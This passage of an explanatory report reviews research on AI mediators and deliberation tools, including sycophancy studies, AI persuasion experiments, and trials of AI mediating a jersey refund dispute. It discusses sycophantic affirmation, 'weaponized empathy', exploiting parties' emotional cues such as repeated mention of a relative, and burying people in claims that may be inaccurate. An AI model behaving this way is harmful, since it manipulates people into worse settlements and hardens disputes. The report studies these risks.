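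Li and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. The closest evidence on how people are affected comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed their own real conflicts, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. An AI mediator with this habit could make both sides more stubborn by affirming each of them in private sessions.

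Those chatbots were given one side of the story and no instructions to settle anything. An AI mediator has both accounts, which may make it less likely to agree with whoever is writing. The models Li and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025 and differed a good deal, so an operator can test models for this habit before choosing one. Li and colleagues also suggest training models to keep an empathic tone separate from their judgment of what the user did. A mediator trained this way could write gently to the buyer and still point out that a screenshot might not prove when the website changed.

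### Tracking the parties and moving them

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) lists clues that a companion chatbot can use to infer someone's mood, such as abrupt replies, repetition, avoidance, and differences between what people ask about and what they keep returning to. Human listeners use similar clues, but they get tired and defensive. An AI mediator could check every message, find that a seller concedes a little after each mention of a nephew, and then might keep mentioning him. Researchers disagree about how accurately models read emotions, but a system could learn which messages come before concessions without identifying any emotion.

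The human mediator Coben and Love describe, who exploits one party's discomfort with silence, does the same thing as an AI mediator that exploits a party's emotions, but with less data. The case for a stricter rule for machines therefore depends on whether they are much better than skilled humans at influencing people.

AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with AI systems or several kinds of human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. The AI also moved people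 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Sensitivity to people's feelings doesn't seem to be the main reason the AI was persuasive. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 in a normal conversation and 12 in a restricted one. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

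If the same is true in mediation, the greater danger may be an AI that overwhelms the seller with reasons to settle. Some of those reasons could be wrong without the seller noticing, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. An operator could reduce this danger by limiting the length and pace of the mediator's messages, which is easier than deciding how much sympathy to allow.

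These experiments differ from a mediated dispute in several ways. The AI was told to persuade people of a particular view. A mediator shouldn't favour either side's terms, though one tuned to produce settlements does favour settling. Participants had little at stake and no opponent in the chat, while the jersey seller has money and a reputation to protect. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, and note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

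The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, most of them about ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is fairly reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise. It is less reassuring about a settlement, because the seller signs while the effect is fresh and will already have paid if doubts return a month later.

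### One setting, many disputes

A bad habit in a company's AI model affects every case the model handles, while a human mediator's bad habit affects only that mediator's clients. Suppose an AI mediator handles 100,000 refund disputes a year, and its soothing tone leads buyers to accept $5 less on average. The sellers keep an extra $500,000 in total, but no buyer loses enough to complain about, and probably none would notice. If thousands of human mediators handled the same disputes, their biases would at least partly cancel out.

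Human mediators can share a bad habit too, as the support for skipping lunch at the Minnesota bar event suggests. A company that discovers the $5 loss can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining every mediator in Minnesota would take much longer. Scale is therefore a better argument for testing machines more thoroughly than for forbidding them to soothe parties. The tests would have to measure total losses across many cases, since a $5 loss can't be detected from a single transcript.

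Testing won't help if the company is content with the results. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its builders gain power by deciding what their models will and won't argue for. The builder of a widely used mediator would in effect decide how angry a customer may sound to a shop.

### Motives that people can't read

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what an AI had inferred about their values. Afterwards, 65% accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% thought it can have them. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", caring language that a system uses to steer people or get information out of them.

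They also use what they call asymmetric relatability to answer the objection that people influence one another all the time. A chatbot seems human enough for people to respond to it socially, but is alien enough to get past their defences. People know that another person might manipulate them for, say, money, status or affection, and can watch for signs of it. A chatbot's objectives lie in its training data and reward functions, where users can't see them, and it has no reputation or feelings of its own at risk.

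Some of this argument applies to any mediation by text, since the jersey buyer couldn't see a human mediator's face in a chat window either. Seeing a face may also help less than people expect. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments on lie detection in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Human mediators also don't always risk much themselves, given legal protections like Oregon's against negligence claims.

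The argument about motives is stronger. A buyer who distrusts a human mediator can ask who pays them and how often they work for this seller, then make a reasonable guess about what they want. Asking the same questions about an AI mediator would reveal its operator's interests, but not a habit the AI learned in training that the operator doesn't know about.

Reading the AI's reasoning may not help either. Participants in the study could see it, but according to Yun and colleagues they couldn't tell whether it served their interests or some hidden aim. The study included no hidden aim, so it didn't test how often people would spot one. But it showed that a fluent explanation can change how people see themselves. One man had said in a survey that his country's security mattered to him. The AI concluded otherwise because he had never mentioned it in the chats, and he began to think the AI was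 right. An AI mediator that told the buyer "What you really want is to be heard" might similarly talk the buyer out of wanting the $75.

Yun and colleagues propose separating supportive messages from suggestive ones. In the jersey dispute, the mediator would acknowledge the buyer's disappointment in one message and present the seller's $50 offer in another, so that sympathy doesn't lead directly into a request. This would partly solve the problem of well-timed sympathy that Coben and Love left open, though it wouldn't help much if the second message arrived right after the first.

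### What a written record allows

People who favor the same standard for machines and humans can point out that much of the evidence against machines comes from tests that nobody could run on a human mediator. Li and colleagues gave the same models the same posts and changed only who seemed to be asking. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to the apps 1,200 times. An operator could run the jersey dispute a thousand times before launching an AI mediator, make the buyer upset in half the runs and the seller upset in the other half, and compare the settlements. The same test wouldn't work on a human mediator, who would remember the dispute by the second attempt.

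An AI mediator's conduct is easier to check afterwards. A caucus with a human mediator usually leaves no transcript, but an auditor could read an AI mediator's private messages to both sides and find out if, for example, it told a buyer that the seller felt regret when the seller had expressed none.

An operator can also give an AI mediator one written policy for every case, such as never using a party's family to get a concession. A tired human mediator might forget such a rule, but a model may not follow it reliably either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to keep messages to a certain length, the models complied only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the instruction daily to get the right average. Compliance with a rule about family would be much harder to check than message length.

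An operator could search its mediation records for signs of undue pressure, but could also use them to find out which pressure works best. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts marked with how far each person's views moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. A mediation company's records would be similar, since they would contain every message, every offer and whether the case settled. They therefore protect the parties only if someone independent of the operator can inspect them and the operator may not use them to train the mediator to win more settlements.

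## Whether AI mediators change emotions, and who gains

The positions so far mostly assume that an AI mediator can change what people feel, but few experiments have tested this during a conflict. In the most direct test, by Hale and Gratch, people wrote slightly calmer messages after an AI mediator stepped in. It is less clear whether they felt calmer, what calmed them, or whether they got a better deal.

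### An early experiment with couples

Software could change people's feelings in an argument before language models were good enough to mediate one. In *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018) had 27 young couples discuss a real disagreement over Skype for ten minutes, with the partners in separate rooms. One partner in each couple heard their own voice through headphones while speaking, and in some couples software made that voice sound slightly calmer. The researchers told the couples only that the study was about how couples use communication technology.

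During the argument, anxiety fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale among people who heard a calmer version of their own voice, and rose in every other group. None of the people who heard the calmer version realised that software had changed their voice, and one thought it was getting lower because they were falling ill.

The evidence is thin. Problems with the heart monitors left only 24 couples to analyse. Anxiety was the only one of the ten emotions people rated that changed. Those who heard the calmer voice didn't think the conversation had gone any better.

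The effect may also depend on people not noticing that their voice has been changed. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, researchers covertly made people's voices sound happy or sad while they talked about how they would feel in familiar situations. This shifted their answers only if they didn't detect the change. But in a second experiment by Costa and colleagues, people who debated a recorded opponent reported feeling more powerful even though they all noticed that their own voice sounded deeper.

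Costa and colleagues think that people who use such software outside a laboratory should always know what it does. A calming technique that works only in secret would fail Coben and Love's test for mediators, so it matters whether an AI mediator's techniques still work when the parties know about them.

### Judging disputes from the outside

An AI mediator has to judge when to intervene before it tries to influence people. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgment on recorded jersey disputes, and *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results. After each exchange in 1,782 disputes, GPT-4 rated the need for a mediator from one to ten without seeing how the dispute ended. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher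 when participants reported more frustration.

The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by the model and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which. Of these, 71 chose the model's intervention and 35 chose the person's. But the judges were bystanders, and no buyer or seller ever received the messages. A message that looks helpful to a bystander can still annoy a seller who has just been called a crook.

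In a further experiment, Hale and colleagues put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes. When the mediators stepped in, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, compared with 77% when they stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators also rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

The researchers later gave each dispute to GPT-4o and measured how closely the human mediator's timing matched the model's. In the half of disputes with the closer match, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

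This pattern could reflect the model's good judgment, but it could also arise because some disputes were easy. The distance is the sum of the gaps, in messages, between when the model would have stepped in and when the human did. If the model would have stepped in after message 4 and the human did so after message 5, the distance is 1; if the human waited until message 8, it is 4. In a friendly dispute, neither steps in much, so the distance stays near zero. In a furious one, the model would step in repeatedly, and a hesitant human would end up with a large distance. A close match may therefore partly reflect a dispute that was going well anyway.

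Hale and colleagues also compared human mediators' reasons for intervening with the model's, excluding disputes in which the human never intervened. Mediators whose reasons matched the model's again had fewer impasses. This result is harder to attribute to other causes, but the comparison still involved no AI mediator.

### The trial with live sellers

Hale and Gratch later ran the missing experiment, in which 164 people in the United States played the seller in the jersey dispute and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had another online participant as mediator, and some had none.

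The human and AI mediators received the same instructions to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible and to consider how recently they had stepped in. The AI also had instructions to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement". GPT-5 mini decided when to step in, and the larger, slower GPT-5 wrote the messages. This kept the chat moving because GPT-5 ran only when the mediator stepped in.

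| | AI mediator | Untrained human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Average interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Negative emotion in the seller's messages, before and after an intervention (0–1) | 0.24, then 0.18 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Positive emotion in the seller's messages, before and after an intervention (0–1) | 0.09, then 0.14 | no significant change | no significant change |

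The fall in negative emotion is the strongest result. People often calm down after a heated moment without any help, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of any mediator who steps in at such moments. Hale and Gratch controlled for this by having GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, and the difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p = .01).

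However, the AI's interventions lowered the average negative score by only 0.06. For comparison, a seller's message in capitals insisting that all sales were final scored 0.9 for anger. Positive emotion rose significantly in the AI group, but that rise did not differ significantly from the changes in the other two groups (p = .11), so the trial doesn't show that the AI was better at encouraging positive emotion.

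The AI group also had the fewest impasses, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The impasse rate was seven percentage points lower with an AI mediator than with no mediator, but with 55 disputes in one group and 59 in the other, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 25 points to an increase of about 11. A trial would need roughly 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points.

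Impasses were also far more common than in the original jersey disputes between two people, where fewer than one in five ended without agreement. The artificial buyer may have been unusually hard to deal with. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that their results may not apply to disputes between two humans.

### What the emotion scores measure

The language model GPT-4.1 produced all the emotion scores from the sellers' messages. To check these scores, Hale and Gratch asked 255 people to rate a sample of 50 messages and compared their average ratings with the model's.

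| Emotion | Correlation between the model and human readers |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

The model's anger scores are reasonably informative, but its sadness scores had little to do with what human readers saw, and its fear scores had almost nothing to do with it. The "negative emotion" score that fell from 0.24 to 0.18 is the sum of all three. Taken separately, none differed significantly between the groups, and fear came as close to significance as anger (p = .07 for both). Part of the drop in negative emotion may therefore come from fear scores that barely track fear.

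Rakshit and colleagues give more reason to trust the anger scores. They compared GPT-4o with an older model, T5. T5 labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as anger. GPT-4o's anger scores also matched participants' own reports of frustration much better than T5's did. Its emotion scores explained almost half of the variation in how buyers felt afterwards about the process and about the seller. In comparable research on deal-making, anger had explained about 5% of the variation in satisfaction.

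But the reports of frustration came from statements such as "I expressed frustration", so they also cover only the emotions people expressed and would miss a seller who was angry but stayed polite. The AI mediator may have calmed the sellers, or it may have taught them that angry messages lead to another interruption.

The scores may also work less well for some groups. Hale and colleagues, who built the collection of jersey disputes, used emotion scores from American disputes to predict how people would feel about the outcome. The predictions explained about 24% of the variation among other Americans but only 5% among South Africans. The researchers couldn't tell whether the scores were less accurate for South Africans or whether emotion affected the outcome differently for them. Rakshit and colleagues warn that automated systems might label some groups as angry and treat them unfairly.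 An AI mediator that mistook directness for anger would keep interrupting people who speak directly.

### Soothing words or better offers

Even if the sellers did feel calmer, the cause may have been the AI's practical suggestions rather than any attention to their feelings. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, while the human mediators did so at 7%. The humans' suggestions were also vaguer. One mediator told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises, whereas the AI specified a refund, who would pay for the return postage and what should happen to the reviews.

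A seller who reads an offer like that has a reason to be less angry, because somebody has finally suggested a way to get rid of the bad review. In that case, the better offer would cause the calm. Hale and Gratch favour the opposite explanation, that calmer people find better deals, but they admit that they haven't shown this. Both could be true, since the same message often acknowledged a complaint and proposed a trade.

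The distinction also matters ethically, because hardly anyone objects to a mediator who calms a seller by finding terms the seller likes. The objections are to a mediator who makes the seller accept the same terms more readily by changing the seller's mood, and we can't tell from this trial how much of that happened.

Seeing both sides' points probably helped the AI find these trades. The human mediators could see the points too, so the comparison was fair, and the AI used them much better. But real parties may hide their priorities from a mediator, or not know them. Even in this simple dispute, sellers who restated their preferences afterwards often ranked the issues differently (a correlation of 0.58).

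### What the sellers knew about the mediator

The sellers learned only after the dispute that the buyer was an AI, and those with an AI mediator learned then that the mediator was too. Hale and Gratch don't report what sellers heard about the mediator before then, but two details suggest that many took it for a person. The original role-play instructions describe the buyer as "another player online", and Hale and colleagues say they deliberately implied a human partner. In the new trial, sellers with an AI mediator also waited about five minutes on average to be matched, although the software could have started at once.

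Sellers in the trial may have believed the AI mediator was human. Rubin and colleagues found that people feel less supported by the same words when they think an AI wrote them, so a mediator that is openly an AI might calm people less. But if sellers calmed down mainly because of specific offers, telling them the mediator was an AI might make little difference. Hale and Gratch didn't test either possibility.

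### How joint gains can hide a loss

Hale and Gratch scored each deal using the 100 points that each side had divided among the four issues beforehand. A person's score is:

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

Here w is the number of points the person gave an issue, and ℓ is how far they got their way on it (1 for completely, 0.5 for a partial refund and 0 for not at all). The joint score is the buyer's score plus the seller's. If either side walked away, both scored zero.

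The researchers also calculated each dispute's integrative potential, which measures how far the two sides' priorities differ and so how much they could gain by trading:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The letters b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. The dot product b · s multiplies the two sides' points for each issue and adds up the results. The length ‖b‖ is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points, and ‖s‖ is the same for the seller. The result is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different issues.

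The AI's advantage over the human mediators in joint score seemed to grow with integrative potential, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The same trend was significant for sellers' own scores (p = .04) but not for buyers' (p = .16). This slightly eases the worry that the AI calmed sellers into bad deals, because sellers seem to have shared in the gains where there was most to gain.

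The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show that sellers did better with the AI than they would have done alone. It measures how the AI's advantage varied between kinds of dispute, so a seller in a dispute with little to trade could still have done worse. Because walking away counted as zero, the scores combine how often people settled with how good their deals were.

A worked example shows what can happen when there is little to trade. It uses the points that Hale and Gratch gave their artificial buyer and the average points of their sellers, but the calculation is original to this report and does not describe an actual dispute.

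| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

For this pair, b · s is 3,089, ‖b‖ is 62.2 and ‖s‖ is 53.9, which gives an integrative potential of about 0.08. Both care most about the refund, so there isn't much to trade. If they agree to withdraw both reviews and neither apologises, the buyer gets 16 points for the removal of the seller's review, the seller gets 30.3 for the removal of the buyer's, and the rest depends on the refund.

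| Refund | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 69.2 | 85.2 |
| Partial | 44.5 | 49.75 | 94.25 |
| Full | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

Moving from a partial to a full refund raises the joint score by about 9 points, because the buyer gains 28.5 and the seller loses 19.45. If a mediator calmed an angry seller, who then agreed to refund the rest of the money, a researcher who looked only at joint gains would count this as a success, even though the seller ended up worse off.

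The same would happen with any seller who gave the refund fewer than 57 points, because the joint score always rises when an issue goes to whoever gave it more points. A developer who trained a mediator to maximise joint gains would in effect train it to press most of these sellers for a full refund.

Adding the two scores also assumes that a buyer's point is worth as much as a seller's. Everyone has 100 points to divide, whether they are desperate or barely interested. The points show what matters most to each person, but not whether the refund matters more to the buyer than to the seller.

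A higher joint score can also mean that both parties are better off. Suppose another hypothetical seller gives 70 points to getting rid of the buyer's review and 10 to each of the other issues. The integrative potential is now about 0.59. If the two sides split the refund and leave both reviews up, the buyer scores 42.5 and the seller 15. If the seller pays in full and both withdraw their reviews, the buyer scores 73 and the seller 70. A mediator who calmed this seller for long enough to notice the second deal would have helped the seller. But the joint score also rises in the case where the seller loses, so an increase isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

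Researchers also have to give an impasse a sensible value when they score outcomes. In the original jersey disputes, Hale and colleagues paid each side a fixed bonus of $0.70 after an impasse, equivalent to about 23 points. On that scale, a buyer who withdrew the review and got no refund would have been better off without a deal. If an impasse counts as zero, almost any deal looks like an improvement, and almost any pressure that produces a deal looks beneficial.

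### Harder disputes with simulated parties

A jersey dispute may also be an easy test for an AI mediator. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) had language models act out 40 disputes based on real public conflicts, in areas from healthcare to international relations. They kept only disputes that the simulated parties had failed to resolve three times without a mediator. They then added eight AI mediators, which, unlike Hale and Gratch's, couldn't see what each party cared about most.

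Their main measure is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. For example, if the parties reach an agreement score of 0.4 out of 1 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap. The best model closed 34% of the gap on average. The mediators did best in disputes over buying and selling, where they closed an average of 41%. They did worst in disputes within organisations, where they closed 17%. The two commercial models in the test were small versions, so larger ones may do better.

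When Yun and colleagues instructed both simulated parties to be emotionally reactive, every mediator did worse than in the standard version of the disputes. Interventions in these conversations helped most when they came early. But the models that intervened fastest after a setback weren't the most effective, and two of them were among the worst at producing agreement. Responding to every outburst with a calming message may therefore not help.

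What the mediator says about emotion may still make some difference. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues compared a general-purpose mediator with one designed to look for obstacles such as negative emotion and misunderstanding. Among parties who took firm positions, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with the specialised mediator and by 7.0 with the general one. The two mediators differed in several ways, so the specialised mediator's attention to emotion may not explain the gap.

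AI mediators can also misjudge when to step in. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models artificial conversations between people from different cultures and asked each model to pick the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The models chose correctly between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Most models chose turns that were too early, often ones with fewer signs of conflict than the rest of the conversation.

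This result may be consistent with GPT-4 giving higher ratings to disputes that were heading for impasse, because a model could detect a bad dispute without being able to identify which moment in it matters. Lee and colleagues allowed only one correct turn per conversation, a stricter test than a real mediator faces, and most of their models were small or old. After extra training on similar conversations, three small models chose the right turn more than 90% of the time, so developers can probably correct much of the problem.

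Simulations can test timing and agreement cheaply, but they can't show whether anyone feels better. A language model playing a furious manager is following an instruction to write angrily, and it may stop when the conversation makes a calm reply more likely. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure satisfaction, fairness or emotional repair. Lee and colleagues note that even a real person who expresses acceptance may only be saving face or avoiding a quarrel.

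### What a decisive trial would measure

A better trial would put two people in each dispute and separate the things that Hale and Gratch's mediator did together. One group would have an AI that proposes trades in plain language and never mentions feelings. Another would have an AI that acknowledges feelings and tries to calm them but proposes no trades. A third would have an AI that does both, and a fourth would have no mediator. If the first group became as calm as the third, the proposed trades would explain most of the effect. A fifth group with trained human mediators would show whether the AI can match professionals.

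The researchers could test who loses points from being calmed by choosing at random whether the AI soothes the buyer, the seller or both. They would then compare each soothed person's individual score with the scores of people in the same role whom the AI had left alone. If soothed buyers and soothed sellers both accepted worse deals than those people, the calming itself would be lowering their scores.

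The researchers could also vary who was in the right. In the present scenario, nobody can say what the website showed. Half of the pairs could get a version in which the seller removed Bryant's name after the sale, and the other half a version in which the buyer misread the page. A good mediator might calm the buyer in both. But if cheated buyers lost as much money from being calmed as mistaken ones did, the mediator would be helping dishonest sellers keep the money.

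Some parties would know from the start that the mediator was an AI that might try to calm them, while others would know only that it was an AI. If both groups became equally calm, operators would have little excuse for not disclosing the technique.

Text scores alone wouldn't be enough to measure feelings, so participants could also rate their anger, guilt and sympathy privately at a few points during the chat. Some could wear heart monitors like those in the couples experiment. After the chat, participants could say what they thought the other side cared about most, which Hale and colleagues already ask in their questionnaire. The answers would help separate people who had come to understand their opponent from people who had just stopped arguing.

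The researchers should contact the participants again some weeks later, show them what the mediator wrote to the other side, and ask whether they still accept the deal. In real disputes, the researchers could also check whether people paid the refunds and removed the reviews. Hale and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's feelings about a deal predict their later negotiating decisions better than its economic value does.

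The basic comparison of four groups, with 800 disputes in each, would need 6,400 people. Hale and colleagues recruited about 4,000 for their original collection and offered each $3.50 plus an average bonus of $1.50. At those rates, paying participants would cost about $32,000. Role-players with a few dollars at stake wouldn't behave exactly like customers who had lost their own money, so a company that mediates real refund disputes would eventually have to repeat the trial with its own customers.

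## Whether AI-assisted deliberation works by changing feelings or by clarifying views

Hale and Gratch couldn't tell whether soothing words or better offers had calmed their jersey sellers. Research on political deliberation, in which people weigh reasons before taking a position on a public question, comes closer to separating the effects of tone and substance. Some of the AI systems it studies look for a position that a divided group can share, while others change the tone in which opponents address each other. If the first kind can help people find common ground without trying to change their emotions, mediators have a weaker justification for trying to change them.

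### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Google DeepMind named its system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

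Groups of about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system treats these predictions as votes and keeps the winning statement.

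It repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members then rank themselves. Each member writes a private criticism of the top-ranked statement. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those. Finally, members choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The round takes about 15 minutes.

An invented example shows what kind of statement tends to win the simulated vote. Statement A proposes lowering the voting age immediately and calls the current law an insult to young people. Statement B proposes lowering it for local elections first. Statement C proposes keeping it at 18.

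| Predicted ranking | Members |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 2 |
| B, then A, then C | 1 |
| C, then B, then A | 2 |

B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, although only one person ranks it first. The Habermas Machine's counting rule, the Schulze method, always selects a statement that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. The rule doesn't take emotion into account, but supporters of the law will rank a statement that calls it an insult last, so heated language tends to lose. The calm tone of the winning statements may be a by-product of looking for words that most of the group will accept.

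Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediator in each group was a randomly chosen member, not a professional, who trained for the role and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

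### Whether the groups became less divided

The researchers asked participants before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position on each question. They scored a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, the same increase as if one person had joined the majority in one out of every five groups and nobody else had switched sides. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

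In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement didn't change, so reading other people's opinions doesn't explain the result. In an exploratory analysis, groups also moved closer together in rounds where they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so a good written compromise may matter more than whether an AI wrote it.

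The main article reports no measure of anger, sympathy or hostility. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), describes participants' survey answers after the discussions. Participants usually felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. These answers ease concerns about manipulation, but they don't show how participants felt about the people who disagreed with them.

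The participants also never spoke to each other, because the system worked only in caucus, and the researchers screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. The Habermas Machine experiment is good evidence that views can converge when nobody is trying to change emotions, but it gave participants little reason to become angry.

### Rewording an argument about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested a system that adjusts tone. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation and had them argue by text chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3.

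At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and suggested three ways to reword it. One restated the partner's point to show the writer understood it. Another acknowledged that the partner could legitimately hold a different view, for example with "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The third was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it, or send the original, and the partner saw only the version the writer sent.

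Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The reworded messages contained more positive emotion, more hedging and more acknowledgement of the other person, but covered the same topics as the originals. Partners of people who used the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood". They also became 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' right to hold and argue for their views. This second effect was about 6 points in chats that lasted for all four planned sets of suggestions, though only 44% of participants were in such chats.

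The people who used the assistant also became more respectful of opponents in general, but didn't have better conversations themselves, probably because their partners had no assistant suggesting kinder replies. Views on gun policy moved slightly, and by no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

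Argyle and colleagues regard the unchanged policy views as reassuring, because the assistant improved the conversation without pushing anyone towards a position. But the researchers did have an emotional aim, which was to make the partner feel understood. That feeling may have been partly mistaken, because a partner who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may credit the writer with a thought that came from GPT-3. The writer at least read the sentence and chose to send it, which makes it more honest than a line that a mediator inserts without asking.

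### Mediating for the audience

Many online arguments have far more readers than participants. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments, including one from 2024 in which Govers and colleagues showed American participants heated online debates with comments from a mediator, either a person or a language model. They tested whether the mediator could make readers' own opinions less polarised, and whether readers would see the debaters as less polarised.

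The mediator used one of five strategies from a standard model of conflict, which classifies behaviour by how assertive and how cooperative it is. An accommodating mediator gives most weight to the other side's concerns, while a compromising one looks for a middle position. An accommodating mediator was about three times as likely as no mediator to reduce polarisation among readers. Forceful and compromising mediators did poorly on this measure. Yet readers who saw a compromising mediator were 22% more likely than those who saw none to think the debaters could reach a consensus.

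One strategy made agreement look possible, but a different one moderated readers' own views. Readers also rated the more cooperative mediators' arguments as stronger, so it is hard to separate the effect of a kind manner from the effect of a persuasive argument. More importantly, the readers were judging other people's dispute. A comment that accommodates one debater might win over a reader but infuriate the other debater.

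### Views and feelings respond to different things

Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested the effects of argument and manner separately in an experiment in which 1,035 American adults talked to an AI. Counterarguments made people's views less extreme. A receptive style, in which the AI showed that it was listening, made their feelings towards political opponents warmer. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it fits the earlier results. People's positions moved when they used the Habermas Machine, which worked on content. Argyle and colleagues' assistant worked on tone, and people who used it felt better understood, but their positions moved no more than they would have without it.

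A study by Tobias Heide-Jørgensen, Gregory Eady and Anne Rasmussen suggests the same. According to King's College London's *The key to better online debate?* (2025), they asked more than 3,000 people in Britain and the United States to write a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them, then had language models argue with them. The AI's approach affected both the civility and the substance of people's replies. But a notice from the University of Copenhagen (2025) adds that a better tone doesn't necessarily change anyone's attitudes.

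Changes in feelings and changes in views can also last for different lengths of time. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), which used no AI mediator, people either wrote or debated from the opposite political perspective. Both activities reduced hostility at first, but only debating kept it lower at follow-up. How long changes in political views lasted depended less on which activity people had done.

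Changing feelings and clarifying views aren't completely separate, because people's feelings about opponents depend partly on what they believe about them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked to a chatbot that defied their expectations, either by disagreeing with them from their own side or by agreeing with them from the other side. These conversations reduced polarisation. Someone who learns that opponents are less uniform than they had thought has a better reason to dislike them less, without needing to be soothed. In the jersey dispute, a screenshot proving that the website changed by accident could do the same for the buyer.

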